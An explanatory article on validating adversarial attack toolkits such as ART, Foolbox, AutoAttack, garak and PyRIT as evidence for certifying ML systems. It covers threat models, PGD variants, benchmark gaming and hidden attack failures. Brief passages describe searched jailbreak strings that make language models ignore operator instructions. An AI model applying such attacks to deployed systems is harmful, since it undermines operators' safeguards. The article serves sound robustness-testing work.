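# Validating off-the-shelf adversarial attack tools for certifying machine learning systems

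## What an attack toolkit does and what a certifier needs from it

An attack toolkit is a reusable software package that generates inputs meant to make a machine learning model fail and reports how often they succeed. Researchers use these packages to compare models and defences under the same attacks. Certifiers, who formally decide whether a system meets stated requirements, need the packages to provide evidence that the system will withstand deliberate attack. The usual choices are public packages such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Foolbox, which attack classifiers, and garak and PyRIT, which attack language models. Whether their output can support a certificate depends partly on what the package contains. It also depends on how the results are weighed, because failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a system is robust than successful attacks are that it is vulnerable.

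An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The standard image case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which tested GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Adding a pattern too faint to see changed the network's label for a photograph, from panda to gibbon in the example reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The pattern shifted each pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the model's error. In another of the 2014 tests, a different type of network misclassified 89.4% of such inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

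Language models are vulnerable to similar attacks. A chatbot's operator gives it instructions in a system prompt, which may include things it must refuse. An attacker uses a search algorithm to find a string of characters that makes the model ignore these instructions when added to a request. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists a test of this kind among many others. The size of a change to text can't be measured pixel by pixel, so the limits on the attacker have to take another form, perhaps the length of the added string or the number of attempts.

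### Threat models and scores

Those limits are part of the threat model, which describes the attacker that a test simulates. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

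For images, threat models usually limit the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed change to the input under a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, which allows at most sending queries and seeing the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the old security principle that a design will not stay secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker, but not the reverse.

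A certifier can test a claim only if it specifies all of this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most ε = 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 0.031 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The claim is narrow, and Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers bounded by a norm are a poor match for real ones, though they think a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

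Toolkits summarise their results in two scores. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated rule. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then flips 360 of those 900. Robust accuracy is 54%. ASR is 40% if only the initially correct images count as attempts, and 46% if all 1,000 count and the 100 images misclassified from the start are treated as successes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by the whole test set, while many papers count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. An ASR is therefore hard to use unless the report states its denominator.

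### The attack as an optimisation problem

For a fixed budget, an attack on a classifier is a search for the worst permitted change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Minimum-norm attacks instead look for the smallest δ that causes an error. Average accuracy is easy to estimate by running a few hundred inputs and taking the mean. The worst case can't be estimated this way, and Carlini and colleagues describe it as usually intractable to compute exactly, so every toolkit approximates it.

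The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for this problem. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function sgn keeps only the direction, so each pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then limits each pixel's total change to ε. For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel of brightness 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. Implementations also clip the result to the valid range of brightness and repeat the run from several random starting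 points inside the budget.

The fast gradient sign method (2014) perturbs an input in a single step of size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed for speed and that taking many small steps works better. Surviving the one-step attack is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust.

To test how good PGD is, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they examined, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. They granted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where PGD had not landed.

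### Inside a toolkit

The toolkit a certifier runs consists of an attack algorithm, the code that implements it, default settings, an interface to the model, a success rule and a report. A change to any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

An attack in a toolkit may differ from the published algorithm of the same name. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) states that the ℓ∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) differs from the original, which needs more computation and does not guarantee that the result stays within ε. Toolkits can also contain bugs and incorrect defaults. The release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.19.2* describe a bug in ART's component for object detectors, where computing the loss altered some of the model's internal parameters, so the gradients were inaccurate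 and the model gradually changed during the test. Safety's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a fix in version 1.15.2 for an argument that describes the layout of the image data, whose default was "false" but should have been "true".

The interface wraps the model so that one attack can run on many kinds of system. A black-box attack in ART needs only predictions from the wrapper, while a white-box attack also needs gradients, which the wrapper approximates where a defence has no usable ones. The wrapper also stores the valid data range. If a tester sets ε = 0.031 for a model that expects brightness from 0 to 255, the attack can barely change the input, and the measured robust accuracy will be misleadingly high.

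An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a change within ε produces the wrong label. For language models, someone has to decide what counts as a forbidden answer. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that search the response for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", alongside trained classifiers, and calls detecting failures a severely challenging open problem.

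By default, garak draws ten responses per prompt, marks a test as failed if any response was undesirable, and reports the failure rate. It also logs each prompt with the model's output and the detector's result. This log may be more useful to a certifier than the failure rate, because it lets somebody else check the failures one by one.

ART has the widest range among the toolkits for classifiers. Besides misleading inputs, it covers poisoned training data, model theft and inference of private information, according to Trusted-AI, the group that hosts it. *AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) counted 60 attacks in ART in June 2024, against 31 in Foolbox and 8 in CleverHans, one of the earliest libraries. The paper presents a rival toolkit, and it classed neither Foolbox nor CleverHans as actively maintained. ART's latest version is 1.20.1, released in July 2025, according to pepy.tech's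 *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Foolbox runs on models written in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, according to PyPI's *Foolbox* page. In June 2026 the package index ecosyste.ms still showed 3.3.4 as its latest release, by then more than two years old. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of attacks rather than a general library. ART includes its own version of AutoAttack, which changed in release 1.19.0 (NewReleases, *ART 1.19.0*), so a certificate that mentions AutoAttack should also state which implementation was used.

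Toolkits aimed at language models, known as scanners, change faster. The consultancy page *Garak Evaluar* lists three garak releases between May and September 2026, the last of them 0.17.0. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* is at version 1.1.0, which *PyRIT Assess* dates to 4 September 2026, six weeks after 1.0.0. Garak mostly runs a catalogue of prepared tests, while PyRIT is closer to a kit for building them. SecurityWeek says PyRIT takes a fixed set of harmful prompts or a template, generates more, and changes tactics according to the responses.

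### Two things called certification

"Certification" has two meanings in this field, which are easy to confuse because both can appear in the same test report. It can mean a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements, or a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the threat model succeeds on a given input. Research papers call the guarantee "certified robustness", though "provable bound" is a safer name. When Nicolae and colleagues write that an ART wrapper makes a classifier "certifiably robust", they mean the mathematical guarantee, not approval by an authority.

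A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that many proof methods work only on networks designed for them and that a proof covers only a specific set of inputs. A certification body may accept a provable bound as evidence, but it still has to decide whether the inputs and the ε in the proof are relevant to the system's use.

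### Why a failed attack settles so little

Most systems have no useful provable bound on their robustness, so the certifier has to rely on attacks. Let R be the true robust accuracy on a given test set under a given threat model, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted change can break. An attack tool measures the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the tool's attacks. This share can't be lower than R, because R counts only inputs that no permitted change can break, but it may be much higher.

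Anyone can also verify a successful attack without trusting the tool, by measuring the altered image's distance from the original, feeding it to the model and reading the label. A failed attack leaves no example to check, so it could mean that no adversarial example exists, or that the attack stopped too early or followed a useless gradient. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the claim is that no attack works. They observe that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them.

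Suppose two laboratories test the same image classifier on the same 1,000 images, with the same ε and the same access to the model. The first measures a robust accuracy of 62% with tool A, and the second measures 48% with tool B. If the pass mark is 55%, only the first laboratory passes the model.

Each tool's result sets an upper limit on R. If tool B's successes survive checking, 520 of the 1,000 images end in a wrong answer, and R is at most 48%. Tool A's result implies that R is at most 62%, which adds nothing to the 48% limit. Averaging the two scores would be meaningless, even though the average equals the 55% pass mark. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about three percentage points either way, too little to bring 48% up to the pass mark.

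Tool A's individual successes can still be useful. If it broke 40 images that tool B missed, the two together leave 440 unbroken, and the bound drops to 44%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting successes per input this way instead of comparing averages.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under weaker attacks that worked without direct access to the model. A white-box attacker could also use those weaker attacks, so the higher figure gives no assurance against that attacker.

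Now lower the pass mark to 45%. Both laboratories pass the model, and the certifier is in a worse position than before, because agreement between two tools is compatible with both being weak. To read 48% as a pass, the certifier needs some reason to think that a better attack would not have pushed it below 45%. That reason has to come from tool validation: evidence that the tool finds the faults it is meant to find, under the conditions in which the certifier will use it. (Safety standards have a formal procedure for accepting a software tool for a stated use, which they call tool qualification.)

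### For and against the standard tools

Those who favour standard toolkits point to the problems of testing without them. Derczynski and colleagues describe ad hoc attacks on language models that are hard to replicate and depend on scarce specialists, with research code that needs heavy modification before it runs on another system. A shared package lets different people run the same tests on different models, and *Foolbox native* (2020) recommends Foolbox for comparing models across software frameworks. NVIDIA's *garak* site states the aim of lifting "the LLM security poverty line", a fair description of how a free scanner helps small firms and small certifiers. A toolkit also gives the certifier some independence, because it can choose the attacks without relying on the developer's own test code. The failures that even a mediocre toolkit finds are valid, and a system that fails under a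 freely available attack should not be certified.

The opposing argument concerns systems that pass. Cinà and colleagues warn that a model that looks robust under a suboptimal attack may be easy to fool with a better one, and that public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. On CIFAR-10, they scored implementations of one self-tuning variant of PGD by how close each came to the best result from any tested attack. The AdvLib version scored 90.9% and the ART version 26%, so a certifier who picked the attack by name could have received either. Carlini and colleagues add that correct code is not enough, because existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences and may do badly against a new one. On this view, an unvalidated tool can leave a certifier worse off than no tool, because it gives a score to a system that nobody has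 seriously attacked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) accordingly evaluates the toolkit itself, with hands-on tests and an analysis of which threats to autonomous AI systems PyRIT does not yet support.

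## What standard attack suites improved

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a new defence usually reported its robust accuracy under an attack they had configured themselves, and a poor choice of step size, loss or number of iterations made the defence look better. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines against this in 2019, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They attributed this to the lack of a test that worked without tuning for each new defence, so they built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks for which the user supplies only the model, the test data, the norm and ε.

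### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the same step throughout the run, and its results depend heavily on the step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so a longer run added little. A PGD attack with 1,000 iterations may therefore be no stronger than one with 100.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. It checks for progress at fixed points that get closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

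- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image it has found so far. For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels, the first step is 16. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the step drops to 8. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the small later ones refine the result. Each update also carries over part of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

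Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy falling from 54.84% under the best single PGD version to 54.00% under APGD. APGD's automatic step-size rule therefore protects a tester from a bad step size but improves little on a good one. The rule also has to be implemented correctly, and library versions of APGD scored very differently in the tests by Cinà and colleagues.

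### A loss that survives rescaling

The usual loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit and written z, and converts the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct class. Its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, and when the model is almost certain of the correct class, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

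A developer can cause this by accident. Multiplying all the logits by 100 pushes p towards 1 and disables the attack, but it leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the model is as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein found one published CIFAR-10 model on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

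$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here y marks the correct class and r the wrong class with the highest logit. The subscripts (1) and (3) mark the highest and third-highest logits of all the classes. The loss is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. If the logits are 10, 8 and 3 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/7, or about −0.29. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −200/700, the same number. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication raises p from about 0.88 to a value that the computer rounds to 1.

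An older loss from Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR, so it still changes with the scale of the logits. On individual models, it did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then with a targeted form of DLR, which aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The targeted form gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted form on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though the untargeted form had five random restarts. The new loss made more difference than the new step rule. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy across the 43 models from 54.00% to 48.53%.

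### Four attacks and one count

Both APGD attacks follow the gradient of a loss to increase it, so they share weaknesses. FAB instead uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and it can succeed on some models where the gradient of the loss is useless. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB because the untargeted one must compute derivatives for every class, which takes too much computation on datasets with many classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, checks the model's scores and keeps the changes that help. If every attack fails on an image, the suite has run 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 iterations of FAB and 5,000 Square Attack queries on it.

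AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it, which is the per-input counting that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose a model classifies ten inputs correctly. Attack A breaks inputs 1, 2 and 3, which leaves a robust accuracy of 70%. Attack B breaks only inputs 3 and 4, which leaves 80%. Together they break inputs 1 to 4, so robust accuracy is 60%, lower than under either attack alone.

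The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's tests of the suite, at ε of about 8/255. It names each model after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Authors' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
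| Kim | 91.51 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the Carmon model, combining the attacks broke only one more image in 10,000 than the best single attack. On the Kim model, it gained about 1.2 points. The main benefit of combining attacks is protection when one of them fails. APGD with cross-entropy barely reduced the Pang model's accuracy, even though the model had no robustness, and FAB broke no images on the Xiao model. Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack across the deterministic models, falling at most 12 points short of the best attack. The largest shortfall was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

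### What happened to published claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, without adapting it to any of them. For 48 of the models, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper claimed. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model for handwritten digits fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the claim, and the model's developers had used a far more computationally intensive attack with 180 restarts.

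They also tested nine cases of randomised defences, using a version of the suite that averaged over several runs of the model and left out FAB. All nine scored lower than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The attack may not account for all of each gap. Some of the original papers measured only a subset of the test images, and Croce and Hein had to retrain models whose developers hadn't released them. These differences could explain a few points but hardly thirty. Smaller gaps can still turn a pass into a fail. One CIFAR-10 model with a claimed robust accuracy of 57.4% scored 54.92% under AutoAttack, just below the 55% mark used in the earlier example.

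These lower numbers don't show how close the suite came to the worst case. For one handwritten-digit model, a mathematical proof puts robust accuracy at 93.32% or more. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so a stronger attack could have lowered that figure by at most 0.64 points. This is a very good result, but it covers only one model, which its developers had trained so that its robustness could be proved. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and explicitly declined to call it the ultimate attack.

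### RobustBench

AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) described in *RobustBench*. The leaderboard fixes the threat model for each dataset, for example setting ε to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures. Developers must have a public paper about the method and share the trained model with the organisers, but they don't have to release it publicly. The organisers may temporarily add an entry without the model, but they mark it "unverified" and may remove it later.

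They also restrict what kind of model can enter:

- It must generally have non-zero gradients. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels, for example, can leave a gradient attack with nothing to follow.
- It must give the same output each time for the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and even the meaning of robust accuracy changes if the label varies between runs.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, because computing gradients through that process is very hard or very expensive.

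Defences outside the leaderboard's rules need adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Croce and Hein had called AutoAttack suitable for randomised defences, but the leaderboard's organisers excluded such defences, noting that averaging over runs is often effective but sometimes insufficient. This exclusion matters for certification because the evidence for AutoAttack's reliability comes mostly from models that satisfy the rules, and a product with a randomised filter in front of its classifier does not.

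Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack could give misleading results even when the rules were followed. Square Attack, a black-box attack, had lowered the Xiao model's robust accuracy to more than 10 points below what the white-box attacks achieved. This is suspicious, because white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. But no warning appears if all four attacks fail, so a certifier also needs other indicators that an attack has failed.

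Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can submit the result. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack figure and the lowest known figure in separate columns. According to a copy of the leaderboard's notes in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, one entry's figure of 64.20% comes from combining AutoAttack with adversarial examples transferred from the model that the entry was built on.

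### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of zero under the ℓ∞ norm. The best entry in March 2021 had 66.56%. A 2024 network now ranks first, with 73.71%, on the current package page, where Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list the downloadable models.

New entries to this leaderboard seem to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, took 98 CIFAR-10 models from it, none newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same 2024 network first. The latest news item on the package page is from May 2022, although the tables include later models.

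The attack suite has held up better than the leaderboard. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) described AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test, and in September *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still called it RobustBench's standard tool. RobustBench's organisers had promised to adopt any new parameter-free attack that consistently did better with similar compute. AutoAttack's continued use could mean that no attack has met that condition or that fewer people are maintaining the benchmark.

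Researchers don't always run AutoAttack unchanged. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out the FAB attack, as too weak to matter on the models it tested, and used only a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. The paper discloses this, but readers of a certificate that cited only "AutoAttack accuracy" wouldn't know.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, chose a weaker attack than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed the accuracy of nearly all models without robust training below 10%, which left little difference between them to study. This makes the suite less useful for research on ordinary models, but it isn't a drawback for certifiers, whose tests should reveal when a model's accuracy collapses under attack.

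### The case for standardisation

A fixed suite makes results comparable. If everybody attacks the same images with the same ε and settings, a difference between two models' results probably comes from the models themselves. *VanillaBench* could compare nearly a hundred networks from the leaderboard's records without attacking any of them again. The published models also give attack developers a common set of targets, and *RobustBlack* (2024) used leaderboard defences to test newer black-box attacks.

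Standardisation also stops developers from choosing a weak test. By attacking with only the cross-entropy loss, a developer could honestly have reported almost 90% robust accuracy for the Pang model, when the actual figure was zero. Under a fixed suite, the developer can still choose which version of the model to submit and, outside the leaderboard, ε and the test images, so a certifier has to set those itself.

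The third benefit is that standard suites save time. Croce and colleagues timed four evaluations on a single graphics processor, which took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours. The results barely changed with different random seeds. An adaptive attack takes a specialist's time and has to start afresh with each defence. An earlier project, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied entirely on outsiders to test them, but Croce and colleagues report that they did so too rarely to give an overview of the field. A mediocre test can be more useful to a certifier than an excellent one that nobody has time to run.

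Language models, unlike image classifiers, are tested without a common suite. *Position* (2025), a paper on their safety evaluations, reports small and fragmented datasets, inconsistent choices of test prompts, buggy toolboxes and a fragmented set of judges. The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect, since a standard suite would not settle what counts as a forbidden answer from a language model.

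### Tuning to a known test

The main objection is that developers can tune their models to a public, unchanging test. AutoAttack's code is free, so a developer can run it on every version of a model and submit the one with the highest score. Croce and colleagues worried about this and gave it as a reason for inviting outside attacks.

The clearest example on the leaderboard is MeanSparse, a modification to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its developers reported that it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model of the time from 71.07% to 72.08%. The RobustBench package page now lists the modified model at 68.94%, about two points below the original. The current leader also scores lower with the modification (73.10%) than without it (73.71%). The organisers aim to list the lowest known figure, so somebody probably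 found a stronger attack on the modified networks. The entry with the transferred examples also scores lower than the model it was built on, at 64.20% compared with 66.56%.

A research group acting in good faith may try twenty modifications and publish the one with the best AutoAttack score. Sometimes that modification will hinder AutoAttack without making the model any harder to fool. A company that needs a certificate has a stronger incentive to keep trying modifications.

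There is also evidence on the other side. When Croce and colleagues surveyed the leaderboard, its best entries all used variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples and had survived years of attempts to break it. For three of the top entries, the developers had added another strong attack to AutoAttack, which lowered robust accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.06 points. If these models had gained their scores mainly by exploiting AutoAttack's quirks, the extra attack would probably have lowered their accuracy more. However, it was related to attacks already in the suite, so a very different attack might still lower accuracy further.

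The risk therefore seems to depend on what the developer has added to the model. For a plain adversarially trained classifier, the AutoAttack figure is likely to be close to the best that known attacks can do. An unusual layer, a change made after training or an extra filter is a reason to trust the figure less. A quick first check is to remove the addition, attack the remaining model and feed the resulting images to the complete one. A certifier can also keep one further attack undisclosed until the test. It should then report the AutoAttack result and the lowest result separately, as the leaderboard does, so that the first can be compared with other models' results and the second counts towards the pass mark.

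## How an attack can fail without anyone noticing

A failed attack produces no adversarial example to check, but each step of the search still produces an image, a loss, a gradient and a predicted label. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses this information to find out why attacks fail on models that are easy to fool. It describes six faults and gives an automatic check, called an indicator, for each. Researchers already knew four of the faults from breaking defences by hand, but written advice had not stopped people from repeating them. Thirteen defences published after the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues were still reported as more robust than they were.

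The indicators work for any attack that follows gradients, whatever limits the threat model sets. They don't cover attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, or the prepared prompts in a language-model scanner.

### The steps of a gradient attack

Pintor and colleagues reduce all gradient attacks to one procedure:

1. Choose a starting point, which can be the original image, a random point near it or an image from another class.
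2. Choose the model whose gradients the attack will follow. This is normally the model under test, but the tester may use a similar model, called a surrogate, if the real one has no usable gradients.
3. For n iterations, compute the gradient of the loss, move the image by a step of size α, and project it back into the permitted range.
4. Return the best image from the whole path, meaning the one that fools the model with the lowest loss.

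Here the attack lowers the loss, whereas the PGD formula given earlier raises it. Only the sign differs.

### Attacking a different model from the one under test

The fault in step 2 is a non-adaptive attack. Some defences contain a component without a gradient, or a separate detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Testers often leave these parts out and attack the network alone. The attack runs normally and finds images that fool it, but many of these images fail against the complete system, which therefore looks robust.

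One defence compressed every image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Its developers tested the defence by attacking the same network without the compression.

The indicator for this fault, "transfer failure", triggers for an image if the adversarial example fools the surrogate but not the real target. It triggered for 78% of the test images when Pintor and colleagues repeated the JPEG evaluation. The remedy is to use a surrogate and a loss that account for every component of the defence. Pintor and colleagues concede this is hard to automate.

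A toolkit user can make the same mistake by accident. Foolbox's *FAQ* has an entry for users whose models correctly classify an image that Foolbox returned as adversarial. According to the FAQ, the most likely cause is that the user evaluates the model differently from the way they described it to Foolbox, perhaps with different preprocessing. A tester will notice the mismatch if they compare Foolbox's result with the real system's, but if they only count the labels from the real system, they will record the model as robust.

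### Gradients that lead nowhere

In step 3, the attack needs a gradient that exists and points in a useful direction. Shattered gradients occur when part of the model isn't differentiable or makes the gradient calculation numerically unstable. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 leaves the filter's output at 96, so the gradient is zero. It gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel, even though raising it to 115 would change the output to 128.

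The "unavailable gradients" indicator needs no threshold. It triggers if the gradient is zero for every pixel or if computing it causes an error. The fix is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real rounding filter when it computes the model's answer, but treats the filter as returning its input unchanged when it computes the gradient. Since rounding changes each pixel only a little, the resulting gradient is usually accurate enough to guide the attack.

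Toolkits sometimes hide this fault for good practical reasons. According to ART's release notes, as reproduced by Safety CLI, its PGD attack was changed to replace gradients that come out as "not a number" with zero and log a warning, so that a long run doesn't crash near the end. The attack then stops changing the affected pixels, but the run still produces a score like any other. A certifier who receives the score without the log can't tell that anything went wrong.

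Stochastic gradients can be computed, but following them doesn't reliably lower the loss. The model may use random numbers when it classifies, or its loss may change sharply between almost identical images. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss L₀ at an image with the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points very close to it:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

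The "unstable predictions" indicator compares the loss at an image with the losses at s = 100 points within a radius r of 10⁻³. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by at most about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps. V is the average difference between the nearby losses and the loss at the image, as a percentage of the loss at the image. The indicator triggers if V reaches the threshold τ of 10%. For example, if the loss at the image is 2.0 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.3 on average, V is 15% and the indicator triggers.

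On the nine models they used to set the threshold, the two with noisy gradients had average values of 0.41 and 1.00, and none of the others exceeded about 0.03. Any τ between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. They chose the low end because they considered it worse to miss a flawed evaluation than to question a sound one. Nine models is a small sample, so a certifier testing an unfamiliar type of model should ask for V itself as well as the yes-or-no result.

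The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages the loss over many random versions of the input and follows the gradient of the average. Each step then takes much more computation. For one of the noisy defences, Pintor and colleagues drew 2,000 samples.

### Stopping early and getting stuck

An attack with good gradients can still run out of steps. The developers of two published defences used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. A step size that is too small has the same effect. To check for this, Pintor and colleagues plot the lowest loss found so far at each iteration, written L̂, and measure how much of the total improvement came in the last k iterations:

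$$D(x) = \frac{\left|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}\right|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

The "incomplete optimisation" indicator triggers if D, the share of the total fall in the best loss that occurs in the last k iterations, reaches the threshold μ. Here k is 10 and μ is 1%. Suppose the best loss falls from 4.0 to 2.0 over 50 iterations, and from 2.1 to 2.0 over the last ten. D is then 0.1/2.0, or 5%, so the attack was still making progress when it stopped. The tester should increase the number of iterations or the step size.

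A ten-step run will trigger this indicator whenever the loss improves at all, because its last ten steps are the whole run. Ten steps is the default for PGD in the source code of Torchattacks, another public attack library. A certifier who accepts a PGD result obtained with that default is therefore almost certainly relying on an unfinished attack.

A flat loss curve doesn't prove that the attack has converged either. PGD with a fixed step can return to an earlier image and repeat the same loop until the run ends. The lowest loss stops improving, so the indicator doesn't flag the failure. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a version of PGD that detects such cycles, stops and restarts from a new random point. It often measured a lower robust accuracy than APGD while using much less computation. The paper also reports that even plain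 PGD was often stronger than untuned APGD on newer network architectures, contrary to Croce and Hein's 2020 results. The differences may be small, since most of the new method's ImageNet results were within 1% of the published AutoAttack scores. Still, an automatic step size doesn't guarantee that an attack will converge when used on a type of model its designers never tried.

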